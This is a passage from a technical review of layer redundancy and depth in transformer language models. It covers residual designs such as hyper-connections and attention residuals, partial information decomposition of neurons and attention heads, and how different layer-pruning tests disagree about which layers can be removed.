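A more direct test is to train models with different residual designs and see which benefit from depth. Wang and colleagues did this in DepthBench, where they made models deeper and narrower while keeping the parameter count at about 400 million. They trained all the models on the same data and tuned the learning rate for each design. The ten designs are Pre-LN, four that change the normalisation (including LayerNorm Scaling and Chen and Wei's modified Post-LN), and five that change how a layer receives the outputs of earlier layers.

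Only two designs improved consistently as the models became deeper and narrower: hyper-connections and the full version of attention residuals, known as Full AttnRes.

| Design | Validation loss, 16 layers | Validation loss, 32 layers | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 2.759 | 2.782 | +2.3% |
| Full AttnRes | 2.751 | 2.718 | −3.2% |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 | −3.0% |

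Both continued to improve up to 70 layers. The differences are small, and Wang and colleagues don't report repeated runs with different random seeds, but the trends held across several model shapes. All four normalisation variants did best at shallow or intermediate depths, or showed only a weak trend.

Narrower models also need fewer parameters for their vocabulary, which leaves more for the layers. To rule this out as an explanation, Wang and colleagues trained another set of models with about 300 million parameters in the layers alone. Hyper-connections and Full AttnRes still improved with depth, even though the total number of parameters fell.

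### How the two designs work

Full AttnRes replaces the residual sum, in which every earlier output has a weight of 1, with a weighted average. Each sublayer has a learned query vector, which it compares with the embedding and with every earlier sublayer's output. Softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1:

input = w₀ × embedding + w₁ × output₁ + w₂ × output₂ + …

The weights depend on the token and can differ between layers. One layer might take 70% of its input from the embedding and 20% from layer 3, while the next takes most of its input from layer 30. A later sublayer can give a late layer's output a large weight at any depth, so that output does not have to be small relative to a long accumulated stream. The query vectors start at zero, so training begins with a plain average of all the sources.

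Hyper-connections keep several residual streams, four in these experiments, which all start as copies of the embedding. Each sublayer reads a weighted mixture of the streams and writes its output to each stream with a separate weight. Another set of weights mixes the streams with one another between sublayers. If H is the table of streams, with one column per stream, the rule is

new H = H × A + output × b,

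where the matrix A mixes the streams and b lists the writing weights. With two streams, for example, the network could keep an early result in the first while several layers write only to the second. A later layer could then read the early result without everything added since. At 24 layers, this design adds only about 300,000 parameters to a model of 405 million.

### What the layers do in each design

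Wang and colleagues applied the causal and permutation scores to 32-layer models. They left out the first quarter of the layers, which are important in nearly every design, and counted the pairs of remaining layers that scored above a fixed threshold.

| Design | Pairs with a causal score above 0.45 | Pairs with a permutation score above 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | About 1% | About 8% |
| Hyper-connections | About 7% | About 35% |
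| Full AttnRes | About 16% | About 46% |

In the two designs that benefited from depth, late layers thus depended more on each other and were harder to swap. The permutation scores may exaggerate how specialised the layers are, because moving a layer can also disrupt the weights that later layers have learned to apply to earlier outputs.

Deletion gave a different result. In the model with hyper-connections, deleting a single later layer usually reduced accuracy on a set of school science questions only modestly, much as in the Pre-LN model. The model with Full AttnRes was sensitive to deletion at more depths, especially at its first and last layers. Extra layers can therefore improve a model even if any one of them can later be removed with little loss.

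### Cheaper and more stable versions

Full AttnRes has to keep every sublayer's output available. Block AttnRes saves memory by summing the outputs within each of about eight blocks and selecting among the block totals. Its loss was lowest at 20 layers (2.715, slightly better than Full AttnRes at 32 layers) and rose to 2.730 at 32. A design can therefore predict text well without benefiting from greater depth.

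Wang and colleagues suggest that the cause of this may lie at the start of the network. Before the first block was complete, layers gave almost no weight to the running total and mostly read the embedding again. This affected the first two layers of the 16-layer model and the first eight of the 32-layer model, so a quarter of the deeper model's layers gained little from being stacked. They did not test a version without this problem.

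Manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) are designed to make training more stable by restricting how the streams mix. The mixing weights cannot be negative, and each row and column of the mixing matrix adds up to about 1. Repeated mixing under these constraints tends to make the streams more alike. If two streams each keep 90% of their own content and take 10% from the other at every step, the difference between them shrinks by a fifth each time, and only about 11% of it remains after ten steps.

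In trained models, the effective rank of the combined mixing was 1.44 to 1.65 with mHC and 2.53 to 2.81 with ordinary hyper-connections, out of a possible 4. The four streams of an mHC model thus provided fewer distinct routes for earlier outputs. The mHC model performed best at 24 layers, and adding more layers did not consistently improve it.

### Cause, cost and scale

Wang and colleagues changed the residual design and kept most other things the same, so their results support the general claim that this design affects how much a network gains from depth. The results give less support to the narrower claim that the growing residual stream is the root cause, because LayerNorm Scaling and the two designs based on Post-LN all limit that growth, yet none of them benefited consistently from extra layers.

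The fixed sum may be a larger part of the problem, since it prevents a layer from selecting among earlier outputs. But access to earlier layers is not enough on its own. MoDA, another of the ten designs, lets attention use keys and values from earlier layers while keeping the ordinary residual sum, and it did not scale well with depth either. Hyper-connections and Full AttnRes may also make training easier in other ways, and these experiments cannot separate those effects from the effect of better access to earlier outputs.

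Deeper models also need more computation and memory than one would expect from their parameter counts. For texts of 4,096 tokens, going from 16 wide layers to 70 narrow ones raised the computation for one pass from about 3.0 to 4.4 trillion operations and more than doubled the memory for stored keys and values. Graphics processors work less efficiently on many small layers in sequence than on fewer large ones. Full AttnRes had the highest peak memory use, and hyper-connections took the most processor time. But extra computation can't explain the whole advantage, because the deeper Pre-LN models also used more computation and did worse.

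The largest models in DepthBench have 1.6 billion parameters and at most 54 layers, and were trained on about 32 billion tokens. At this size, Full AttnRes still improved with depth, but hyper-connections no longer showed a clear benefit. In one run with hyper-connections at 500 million parameters, the gradient exploded. Wang and colleagues attribute these problems to the sensitivity of hyper-connections to training settings, which they did not tune separately at the larger sizes. The best design at 400 million parameters may therefore not be the best at 100 billion.

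Two much larger language models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, use related designs, but this does not show how they would have performed with Pre-LN. DepthBench also does not establish whether extra depth improves reasoning in practice. Deeper models with hyper-connections or Full AttnRes generally assigned higher probabilities to reference solutions for mathematics and programming problems, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether the models could produce correct solutions.

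## The view that redundancy is information shared between parts

On this view, the redundancy between two parts of a network is the information that both carry about some target, such as the correct label for an image. Researchers can measure it using information theory. The same mathematics defines synergy, the information that two parts carry only together. Researchers have mostly applied these ideas to neurons and attention heads, so the results are less direct evidence about whole layers than deletion tests are.

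### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

The entropy of a target Y, written H(Y), measures uncertainty about it in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information between a source X and the target is the average amount by which knowing X reduces that uncertainty:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y given X).

The mutual information is one bit if X always matches the coin, but only 0.19 bits if X matches it three times out of four. Rotating a state or relabelling its values doesn't change the mutual information, so this measure can detect an overlap that cosine similarity misses.

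Two sources may repeat each other, so adding up what each reveals can count the same information twice. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, divides the total into four amounts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergistic

I(X₁; Y) = redundant + unique₁

I(X₂; Y) = redundant + unique₂.

If the target is a random bit and both sources are copies of it, each source provides one bit of information about the target. Together they still provide only one bit, so the whole bit is redundant.

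Now suppose the sources are two independent random bits and the target is their XOR, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Knowing only one source gives no information about the target, which is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Knowing both determines the target, which gives one bit of synergy. Losing either source therefore removes all the information about the target, whereas in the copy example it removes none.

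### Why there is no agreed formula

The decomposition has three equations and four unknowns. The copy and XOR examples have only one solution because none of the four amounts may be negative, but most cases have more than one. Suppose the sources are again two independent random bits, and the target is the pair of them. Each source gives one bit of information about the target, and together they give two. The equations then allow any redundancy from 0 to 1 bit, as long as the synergy equals the redundancy.

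Intuitively, each source seems to have one unique bit and nothing is redundant, and a definition from Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) gives this answer. A common alternative defines redundancy as the smaller of the two sources' mutual informations with the target, which gives one redundant bit, one synergistic bit and no unique bits. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, acknowledge that this minimum formula can give nonzero redundancy for uncorrelated sources. Some researchers accept such results as "mechanistic" redundancy, which comes from how the sources determine the target rather than from correlation between them.

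The disagreement is unlikely to end with a formula that satisfies everyone. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, used an automated theorem prover to check which of the proposed requirements are compatible. They conclude that researchers should not expect these measures to keep all the convenient properties of ordinary mutual information.

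The number of amounts to calculate also grows rapidly with the number of sources. With three sources, for example, one amount is the information available either from X₁ alone or from X₂ and X₃ together. There are 4 amounts for two sources, 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and about 7.8 million for six. A full decomposition is therefore infeasible for a layer with thousands of neurons, whichever formula is used.

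### Average redundancy and vulnerability

Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, avoid both problems by calculating averages over the whole decomposition. For each piece of information, they count how many single sources can provide it, which they call its degree of redundancy. They also count how many sources it cannot do without, which they call its degree of vulnerability. For n sources, the averages are

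redundancy = [I(X₁; Y) + … + I(Xₙ; Y)] / I(all sources; Y)

vulnerability = [I(X₁; Y given the rest) + … + I(Xₙ; Y given the rest)] / I(all sources; Y).

The mutual information of one source includes every piece of information that the source can provide on its own, so adding these terms counts each piece once for every source that can provide it. The second formula works in the same way, because each of its terms contains exactly the information that is lost when one source is missing. Every valid decomposition gives the same two averages, even if it divides the information differently.

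Both averages run from 0 to n, as these examples show.

| Sources and target | Redundancy | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of the target | 3 | 0 |
| Three bits whose XOR is the target | 0 | 3 |
| One copy of the target and two irrelevant bits | 1 | 1 |
| Three sources, any two of which reveal the target, though none does so alone | 0 | 0 |
| Two bits whose XOR is half of the target, and two copies of the other half | 1 | 1 |

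In the fourth example, the information is synergistic but is still available after the loss of any one source, so synergy is not always fragile when there are more than two sources. The last example mixes pure synergy with pure redundancy but has the same averages as the third, so the averages can hide opposite arrangements in different parts of a network.

The calculation needs only 2n + 1 information terms, which is 11 for a layer of five neurons. Terms that involve many neurons at once can still take a lot of computation.

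### Neurons in image networks

Mutual information is hard to apply to an ordinary network. The network's activations are continuous and contain no randomness, so almost any two images produce different states, and in theory every layer retains everything about its input. Gutknecht and colleagues therefore used networks in which each neuron has eight possible activation levels and its activation is rounded randomly to one of the two nearest. They treated the training images as the entire population. This let them calculate the information exactly, but the results describe only how the networks encode those images.

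Their main test used ten small classifiers of handwritten digits, with different starting weights. Each had five hidden layers, three of them with five neurons each, so that size could not explain differences between those three. Redundancy about the correct digit rose sharply in the first pass through the training data. By the end of training, the first of the three layers was less redundant than either deeper one in every run, and it was also more vulnerable. Neither of the two deeper layers was consistently more redundant than the other, so redundancy increased after the first of the three layers but did not rise steadily with depth. Repeating the analysis with six and ten levels gave much the same trends.

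Gutknecht and colleagues then set one neuron at a time to zero. Accuracy tended to fall more when more of the layer's information about the digit depended on that neuron, with rank correlations of 0.47, 0.61 and 0.83 in the first, second and third layers. In other networks, they silenced one random neuron of a layer at each training step, a form of dropout. This cut the layer's vulnerability by a factor of about a hundred and hardly changed accuracy. Removing a neuron from such a layer after training lowered accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with 2.8% to 16.9% in the standard networks.

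A neuron with no vulnerability may still be necessary in practice. The information it carries exists elsewhere in the layer, but the later weights may not be able to use that other copy. Training determines whether a network can use shared information to do without a part.

These results concern redundancy between neurons in the same layer. The method would be less informative for whole layers in a plain stack like this one, because a later layer cannot contain any information about the label that the earlier layer lacked. The equations would classify all of the later layer's information about the label as redundant, even if that layer had put it into a form the output could use.

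A second experiment used convolutional autoencoders, which compress images of faces through a narrow middle layer and then reconstruct them. The largest layers had 2,048 activations. The reconstructing layers were more redundant than the compressing layers of the same size, and vulnerability was close to zero throughout. Gutknecht and colleagues suggest that the narrow layer discards some of the image, leaving the later layers with less information to spread over the same number of neurons. If so, the rise in redundancy after the middle layer depends partly on the shape of the network.

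### How many neurons one has to read

*A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) defines an earlier measure, representational complexity, which is roughly how many neurons one has to read together to recover a typical piece of information about the label. It is 3 when the label is the XOR of three neurons' bits and 1 when each of the three neurons holds a copy of the label. In digit classifiers, it fell towards 1 over training and from layer to layer, as the label became readable from single neurons.

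A complexity of 1 can mean that a single neuron holds the information or that every neuron does. The average redundancy distinguishes the two cases, and its rise in the digit classifiers indicates that several neurons came to hold the same information. Gutknecht and colleagues reused standard classifiers from the earlier study, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other. Their averages describe the same networks more precisely and, unlike Ehrlich and colleagues' measure, do not depend on a particular formula for redundancy.

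### A synergistic core in language models

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, report a different pattern in language models, where attention heads in the middle layers interact mostly through synergy and those in the early and late layers mostly through redundancy. They found this in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, showed a similar pattern when they analysed its experts instead of its heads.

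They gave each model 60 prompts, from grammar corrections to imaginative writing, and let it generate 100 tokens for each. At each token they recorded the length of every head's output vector, which gave one series of 100 numbers per head and prompt. They analysed the heads in pairs because a decomposition over all heads at once would be impossible.

The target in this analysis is the pair's own activity at the next token, rather than the correct answer. An extension of the method to time series divides the information that two heads carry about this target into 16 amounts, according to the form it takes at each of the two times. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use two of these amounts, the information that is redundant at both times and the information that is synergistic at both times. They average each over all the pairs that include a given head, rank the heads on both, and subtract the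 redundancy rank from the synergy rank. In a model with 100 heads, a head with the 90th-lowest synergy and the 20th-lowest redundancy would score 70. The average score of the heads in each layer rises towards the middle of the network and then falls.

The scores are relative, so some heads must rank highest even in a network with very little synergy. A high score therefore does not show that synergy exceeds redundancy in bits. Using only the length of a vector also discards its direction. A head that outputs (3, 4) at one token and (4, 3) at the next appears not to have changed, because both vectors have length 5.

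Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues examined Pythia-1B at successive stages of training to test whether the transformer's design alone produces the curve. The scores looked random at the earliest steps, and the curve formed gradually as training continued. They conclude that untrained networks lack the pattern. This is good evidence that training matters, but it comes from one model.

### Disturbing and training the core

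Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether the synergistic heads matter. In the first, they switched off heads in order of their scores, starting with the most synergistic. This changed the models' predictions more, as measured by KL divergence, than switching off heads in random order. In the second, they added noise to the weights of a quarter of the heads and tested the models on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when they added the noise to the most synergistic heads and least when they added it to the most redundant ones.

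Synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, so both experiments also compare middle heads with heads elsewhere. Middle heads could matter more for mathematics for a reason unrelated to synergy. Comparing high-scoring and low-scoring heads within the same layer would separate the two explanations.

The same problem affects the fine-tuning results. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics, updating only the more synergistic half of its heads, only the more redundant half, or a random half. With reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and is rewarded for good answers, updating the synergistic half gave the highest accuracy over five runs each, about 1.4 standard deviations above the random half and 5 above the redundant half. With supervised training on worked solutions, there was no significant difference.

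They suggest that the contrast arises because reinforcement learning promotes generalisation and supervised training promotes memorisation. But the reinforcement learning used MATH training problems and the test came from the same benchmark, so the experiment does not show better transfer to new kinds of task. The two methods also used different training data. The experiment does show that the choice of heads can matter in one small model.

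### What the formula may add

The choice of redundancy formula could affect the core itself. The study's methods section gives Williams and Beer's original formula, but Riedl and Rosas say the study used the minimum formula. Rosas co-wrote both papers. Both formulas can assign redundancy and synergy to unrelated sources.

The effect is larger in the version for time series. Suppose each of two unrelated heads holds a random bit that carries over unchanged to the next token. Under either formula, the 16 amounts then include two bits of lasting synergy and no lasting redundancy, with negative amounts elsewhere to balance the total. One would expect two bits of unique information instead, because each head predicts only itself.

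A head could therefore rank as synergistic because its activity is steady over time and unrelated to that of other heads, without taking part in any joint computation. The comparison with untrained Pythia does not rule this out, since training may change how steady and correlated the heads are. One could test this by scoring artificial time series that preserve each head's fluctuations but remove any dependence between heads. If the curve still appeared, it would not be evidence of integration.

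Results from vision-language models also show how much the choice of sources and target matters. In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) treated a model's image and text inputs as the sources and its multiple-choice answer as the target, using the definition from Bertschinger and colleagues. They read the answer at each depth with the logit lens and found that synergy typically peaked in the middle-to-late layers, often declined a little, and then jumped at the final layer. The final jump may partly reflect the lens, which works best on the last state. Still, late layers can look highly synergistic when the sources are an image and a question, even though they can look redundant when the sources are pairs of heads.

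### The comparison with the brain

A 2022 study of the human brain by Luppi and colleagues found more redundancy in sensory and motor areas and more synergy in areas associated with complex thought. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues took their method from this study. They see early and late layers as the counterparts of the sensory and motor areas, and suggest that synergy may be a fundamental property of intelligence.

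Gutknecht and colleagues found a partly similar pattern in magnetic brain recordings from 54 resting adults. Information reaching sensorimotor areas was highly redundant, while information reaching association areas depended more on particular sources. This supports the brain half of the comparison with a measure that needs no redundancy formula. However, the two research groups overlap, and individual brains often differed considerably from the average.

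The comparison between brains and language models is looser. Brain activity unfolds in physical time, whereas a "time step" in a language model is one generated token, during which every layer runs once. In both systems, the input and output ends differ from the middle, but many kinds of processing could produce that similarity. The two sets of results may also share biases because they come from the same pairwise method and ranking.

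### Why synergistic middle layers can still be removable

Pruning studies have found that many middle layers can be removed, which seems to contradict the claim that these layers form a vital core. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that those studies used tasks that need little integration of information. The effect of pruning does vary with the task, but they did not test their explanation by skipping whole layers.

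The two findings are compatible even without it, because they come from different measurements. A synergy score measures the joint information in pairs of heads, while a deletion test measures the loss when a layer is removed. Suppose the XOR of two heads in layer 14 gives the answer to a question, and the XOR of two heads in layer 17 independently gives the same answer. Both pairs are fully synergistic, yet deleting layer 14 loses nothing, because the pair in layer 17 still gives the answer. Later components may also make up for a missing head during the same forward pass, an effect researchers call self-repair.

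The interventions also differ. Skipping a layer adds nothing to the residual stream, whereas a head with noisy weights adds a corrupted output that later layers may use. The most synergistic quarter of the heads can also span many layers. In a 32-layer model with the same number of heads in each layer, that quarter contains as many heads as eight whole layers.

Early layers show the opposite mismatch. Their heads rank as redundant, and disturbing the most redundant heads did the least damage in the MATH experiment, but deleting the first layer ruins most of the language models tested. The experiment on heads left the MLPs intact, while deleting a layer removes its MLP too. A layer can therefore contain redundant heads and still perform computation that the rest of the network cannot replace.

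## Do different tests find the same redundant layers?

Tests of redundancy often identify different layers of the same network as redundant. This is expected when the tests measure different properties, but researchers regularly infer one property from another. Most often, they infer that a network can do without any layer that barely changes the direction of the residual stream. This inference holds in some cases and fails badly in others. Even two deletion tests can disagree if they use different texts or define damage differently.

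### A small update that decides the answer

The update (0, 1) to a stream of (10, 0) showed that a layer with a tiny Block Influence can determine the output. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) extends this to any set of labelled inputs and any small score ε. It proves that one can build a transformer that labels all of those inputs correctly, but gets them all wrong without the layer that has the lowest Block Influence, which is exactly ε.

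The simplest version of their construction has three layers and three coordinates. Suppose the model answers A if the first coordinate of the final state is larger than the second, and B otherwise, and that the right answer is A. With convenient numbers, the layers work as follows.

| Step | What it does | State afterwards | Block Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Sets the starting state | (0, 1, 0) | – |
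| Layer 1 | Adds 10 to the third coordinate | (0, 1, 10) | 0.90 |
| Layer 2 | Adds 1 to the first coordinate | (1, 1, 10) | 0.005 |
| Layer 3 | Adds ten times the first coordinate to itself and subtracts 10 from the third | (11, 1, 0) | 0.89 |

Without layer 2, layer 3 has nothing to multiply, so the final state is (0, 1, 0) and the model answers B. Deleting layer 1 changes only the third coordinate, which doesn't affect the answer. Block Influence therefore gives its highest score to layer 1, the only layer that can be deleted without changing the answer. Increasing the 10 brings layer 2's score arbitrarily close to zero.

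The theorem is about specially constructed networks, so it does not establish how often training produces such layers. But both conditions are plausible in a trained model, since later layers can amplify a small early change, and much of what a language model adds to the residual stream may be irrelevant to a particular test.

### How often Block Influence misranks layers

To see what happens in practice, Hinostroza and colleagues deleted single layers from Mistral, Pythia and OLMo models with 32 layers each, using ten datasets. They measured the share of above-chance accuracy that the model lost:

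relevance = 1 − (accuracy without the layer − chance) / (full accuracy − chance).

If guessing gives 25%, for example, a fall in accuracy from 65% to 35% gives a relevance of 1 − 10/40, or 0.75. The first two and last two layers, which are plainly important, were left out. Among the other 28, the correlation between Block Influence and the change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. A negative correlation is expected, since deleting a layer with a higher score should lower accuracy more. Even in Pythia, Block Influence accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the change in accuracy.

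Layer 16 of OLMo resembles layer 2 in the constructed example. It has a low Block Influence, but deleting it lowered accuracy by 66% on average, and to chance level on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

Hinostroza and colleagues also ranked the 28 layers by Block Influence and by loss of accuracy, for each model and dataset. A layer's two ranks differed in 93.8% of cases, and they counted each difference as a misjudgement. This figure is not very informative by itself, because ranking a layer 11th instead of 12th counts as a misjudgement, and a random order would be wrong in 27 of 28 cases, or 96.4%. Many layers also reduce accuracy by almost the same amount when deleted, so sampling error may decide their order, in which case no measure could match every rank. Substantial misjudgements occurred in 53.6% of cases. The correlations and layers such as OLMo's 16th are better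 evidence than either percentage.

Part of the disagreement may arise because, for four of the datasets, the researchers averaged Block Influence over long sequences of joined texts but measured accuracy only at the last token of each text.

### Why replacement and interchange disagree

Tests that exchange layers measure the effect on the output directly, but they too can disagree. Suppose that two neighbouring layers add the updates f(h) and g(h), in that order. The original network computes

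h + f(h) + g(h + f(h)).

Interchanging the layers gives h + g(h) + f(h + g(h)). Copying the first layer over the second gives h + f(h) + f(h + f(h)). If the updates are small, the resulting changes are approximately

interchange: f′g − g′f

replacement: (f − g) + (f′f − g′f),

where f′ and g′ are the derivatives of the two updates, and everything is evaluated at h. Interchange leaves only the interaction terms, which record how much each layer's output depends on the other's. Replacement also leaves the whole difference between the two updates. Garcia reaches a similar conclusion under simplifying assumptions, and it explains why interchange did less damage than replacement in all his tests.

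If interchanging two neighbouring layers has little effect, this therefore suggests that they work almost independently. It does not show that they do similar work or that either is unnecessary. The interaction terms also shrink when both layers are weak, which may be why interchange can help find removable layers.

In GPT-2 Medium, the replacement distance between two layers is a poor guide to how much damage removing one of them does. Of the 276 pairs of layers, 98 had a distance below 0.10, and 18 of those were below 0.05. Deleting layer 5, from the closest pair, raised perplexity by 5.1%, while deleting layer 15, which is in none of the ten closest pairs, raised it by 5.4%. Over all 276 pairs, the correlation between a pair's distance and the damage from removing its less important layer was −0.23. Garcia interprets this as support for the measure, but as he defines the two quantities,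 a negative correlation means that removal tended to do slightly more damage in closer pairs.

### Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B

Garcia then compared several ways of choosing which layers to delete from two larger models. One, SLEB, retests the remaining layers on a calibration text after each deletion. The table gives the increase in perplexity, with the number of the chosen layer in brackets.

| Basis for choosing | Qwen3-8B, one layer | Qwen3-8B, three layers | Llama-3.1-8B, one layer | Llama-3.1-8B, three layers |
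|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange | 2.5% (17) | 10.2% | 9.2% (25) | 40.3% |
| Replacement | 11.2% (32) | 48.1% | 9.2% (11) | 39.1% |
| SLEB | 2.5% (17) | 11.2% | 9.2% (11) | 28.3% |
| Block Influence | 2.5% (17) | 20.3% | 24.1% (2) | 489.5% |
| CKA | 9.6% (7) | 24.3% | – | – |
| Random choice | 6.6% (10) | 17.2% | 20.2% (3) | 40.4% |

On Qwen3-8B, interchange and replacement gave quite different results. Of the 102 pairs tested, 18 had an interchange distance below 0.10, but the lowest replacement distance was 0.171, so even the best candidates for replacement were poor. Interchange and Block Influence both selected layer 17. CKA did worse than a random choice.

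On Llama-3.1-8B, 27 of the 31 neighbouring pairs had a replacement distance below 0.05. For three deletions, the interchange test selected layers 24, 25 and 26 and the replacement test selected layers 9, 10 and 11, but deleting either set did nearly the same damage. Neither test did noticeably better than the random choice, and SLEB did better than both. A network may therefore have no single set of redundant layers.

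The ranking of methods also depends on how one judges them. Over all the tested pairs in Qwen3-8B, replacement distance had a correlation of 0.78 with the damage caused by removal, compared with 0.62 for interchange. Replacement ordered the pairs better overall, but the few layers it ranked lowest were bad choices for removal. Interchange achieved its 10.2% only when Garcia took all three layers from the range 15 to 21. Spreading the deletions out gave 15.3%, close to the random result. The perplexity figures come from only about 5,000 words of text.

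### Deletion depends on the text and the objective

A researcher who tests a layer's importance by deleting it doesn't need to infer that importance from the states, but must still choose a text and a measure of damage. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) calls this pair the calibration configuration and compares two of them on three 8-billion-parameter models. One measures perplexity on C4, a collection of web text. The other measures the margin between the likelihoods of right and wrong answers to commonsense questions.

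For each configuration, seven search methods chose seven or nine layers to delete. The simplest method, one-shot selection, tests each layer once. With perplexity, the methods mostly chose runs of neighbouring layers in the middle and later parts of the network. The layers they chose with the question margin were more scattered. The search methods usually chose similar layers for the same configuration.

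In *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) deleted the same number of layers from two of the same models, choosing the layers by the similarity of states. Both studies report the same perplexity for the intact models on the WikiText-2 test, so the results below are reasonably comparable. None of the models received further training.

| Basis for deleting seven layers | Study | Llama-3.1-8B perplexity | Qwen3-8B perplexity |
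|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | Both | 6.24 | 9.71 |
| Perplexity after single deletions | Kim and colleagues | 14.74 | 17.53 |
| Cosine similarity between all layers | Yun and colleagues | 27.88 | 22.18 |
| Block Influence | Yun and colleagues | 63.42 | 230.98 |
| Question margin after single deletions | Kim and colleagues | 110.06 | 8,623.8 |

Deletion tests gave both the best and the worst results in this table. Choosing layers by perplexity had an advantage because the criterion was much like the final test. Deleting the layers chosen by margin left Qwen3-8B almost useless at predicting text, but it still averaged 55% across six tests of commonsense, science and reading, compared with 74% for the intact model and about 38% for guessing. Whether a layer can be removed therefore depends partly on the task.

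The two configurations differ in both objective and data, so we can't tell from these results which matters more. Hinostroza and colleagues came closer to varying the data alone. They removed a quarter of LLaMA3-8B, choosing what to delete by accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The reduced model scored 58.0% on MMLU when the questions came from eight benchmarks, including MMLU, but 44.8% when they came only from ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions. Changing the data therefore changed what was deleted, even with the same kind of objective. The effect of deleting a single layer can also vary sharply between tasks. Deleting layer 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on mathematics instructions and about 1% on programming instructions.

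Kim and colleagues conclude that the configuration affects the choice of layers and the resulting perplexity much more than the search method does, but they say the two have comparable effects on question-answering accuracy. With nine layers deleted from Qwen3-8B, average accuracy was 53.3% after one-shot selection and 60.6% after the best search. Each search used 64 calibration texts and one random seed, so some of the differences may be noise.

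How layers are chosen for deletion can matter because layers interact. The damage from deleting two together can differ from the sum of the damage from deleting each alone, so layers that are individually removable may not be removable together. When Hinostroza and colleagues deleted eight layers from Mistral in one step, its accuracy on mathematics instructions fell to 0.22. When they retested the remaining layers after each deletion, they removed a different set of eight and accuracy was 0.44.

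### How much similarity comes from accumulation

Cosine similarity gives much the same ranking whatever the dataset, which makes it look like a stable property of the network. But some similarity between layers is inevitable when each state contains all the earlier updates. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* calculates how much to expect. Its score, D_eff, uses ρ(k), the average CKA between layers that are k apart in a network of L layers:

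D_eff = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k)),

where the sum runs from k = 1 to L − 1. There are L − k pairs of layers at distance k, so multiplying ρ(k) by (1 − k/L) gives their total similarity divided by L. If S is the total similarity over all pairs, the formula becomes

D_eff = L² / (L + 2S).

If all pairs have zero similarity, S is 0 and D_eff equals the number of layers. If all states are identical up to rotation and scale, D_eff is 1.

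Now suppose that every layer adds an update of the same typical size, unrelated to all the others. State 2 contains two updates, and state 3 contains the same two plus a new one. In general, a later state j contains all i updates of an earlier state i, and the CKA between them is i/j. In a four-layer network, the similarities are as follows.

| | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
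| Layer 2 | – | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Layer 3 | – | – | 3/4 |

They add up to 3, so D_eff = 16 / (4 + 6) = 1.6. At any depth, the average similarity over all pairs is exactly 1/2, which gives

D_eff = 2L / (L + 1).

In this example, D_eff is 1.94 for 32 layers and stays below 2 however deep the network is. Every layer still contributes something new, so a low D_eff doesn't mean that a network uses only one or two of its layers. Neighbouring layers also look almost identical under CKA, which would be 0.97 between layers 31 and 32, although their updates have nothing in common.

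A D_eff below this reference value can be informative. The researchers measured sixteen language models on 10,000 passages of web text and found the following gaps.

| Models | Gap below the reference |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, five sizes | 32–44% |
| OLMo-2, three sizes | 40–41% |
| Pythia, five sizes | 23–28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B | 21–24% |
| Gemma-3-12B | −18% (above the reference) |

D_eff cannot fall below 1, so the largest possible gap is just under 50%. For a 32-layer model, gaps of 24% and 41% correspond to average similarities of about 0.67 and 0.87, compared with 0.5 for unrelated updates. In most models, the states are clearly more alike than they would be if each layer simply added an unrelated update.

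The researchers checked several explanations. The first token of a text can have an enormous state, which distorts an average over tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the length of this state peaked at 310 times that of other tokens' states, and leaving out the first token widened the gap from 24% to 41%. Gemma-3-12B moved below the reference under every control, with gaps of 27% to 42%. When the researchers scaled all states to the same length, or removed the direction in which they varied most, all sixteen models fell below the reference.

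They also recalculated the reference using each model's actual update sizes, both with and without the initial embedding, and all sixteen models still fell below it. When they also included the measured similarity between updates, all sixteen lay above the new reference. The gap therefore seems to come largely from updates that resemble one another, but real states are more varied than the average size and similarity of the updates would predict.

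Similar updates could be overlapping corrections, as the averaging view holds, or separate contributions that happen to share a large component, and D_eff doesn't distinguish the two. It also doesn't register any layer that only rotates the states, because rotation doesn't affect CKA.

### Similar layers far apart

In *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, Usama and Jung (2026) counted layer pairs with a CKA of at least 0.8 in thirteen models. Among these, pairs of non-neighbouring layers outnumbered pairs of neighbours by 3.6 to 15.9 times, which they interpret as functional redundancy spread across the network.

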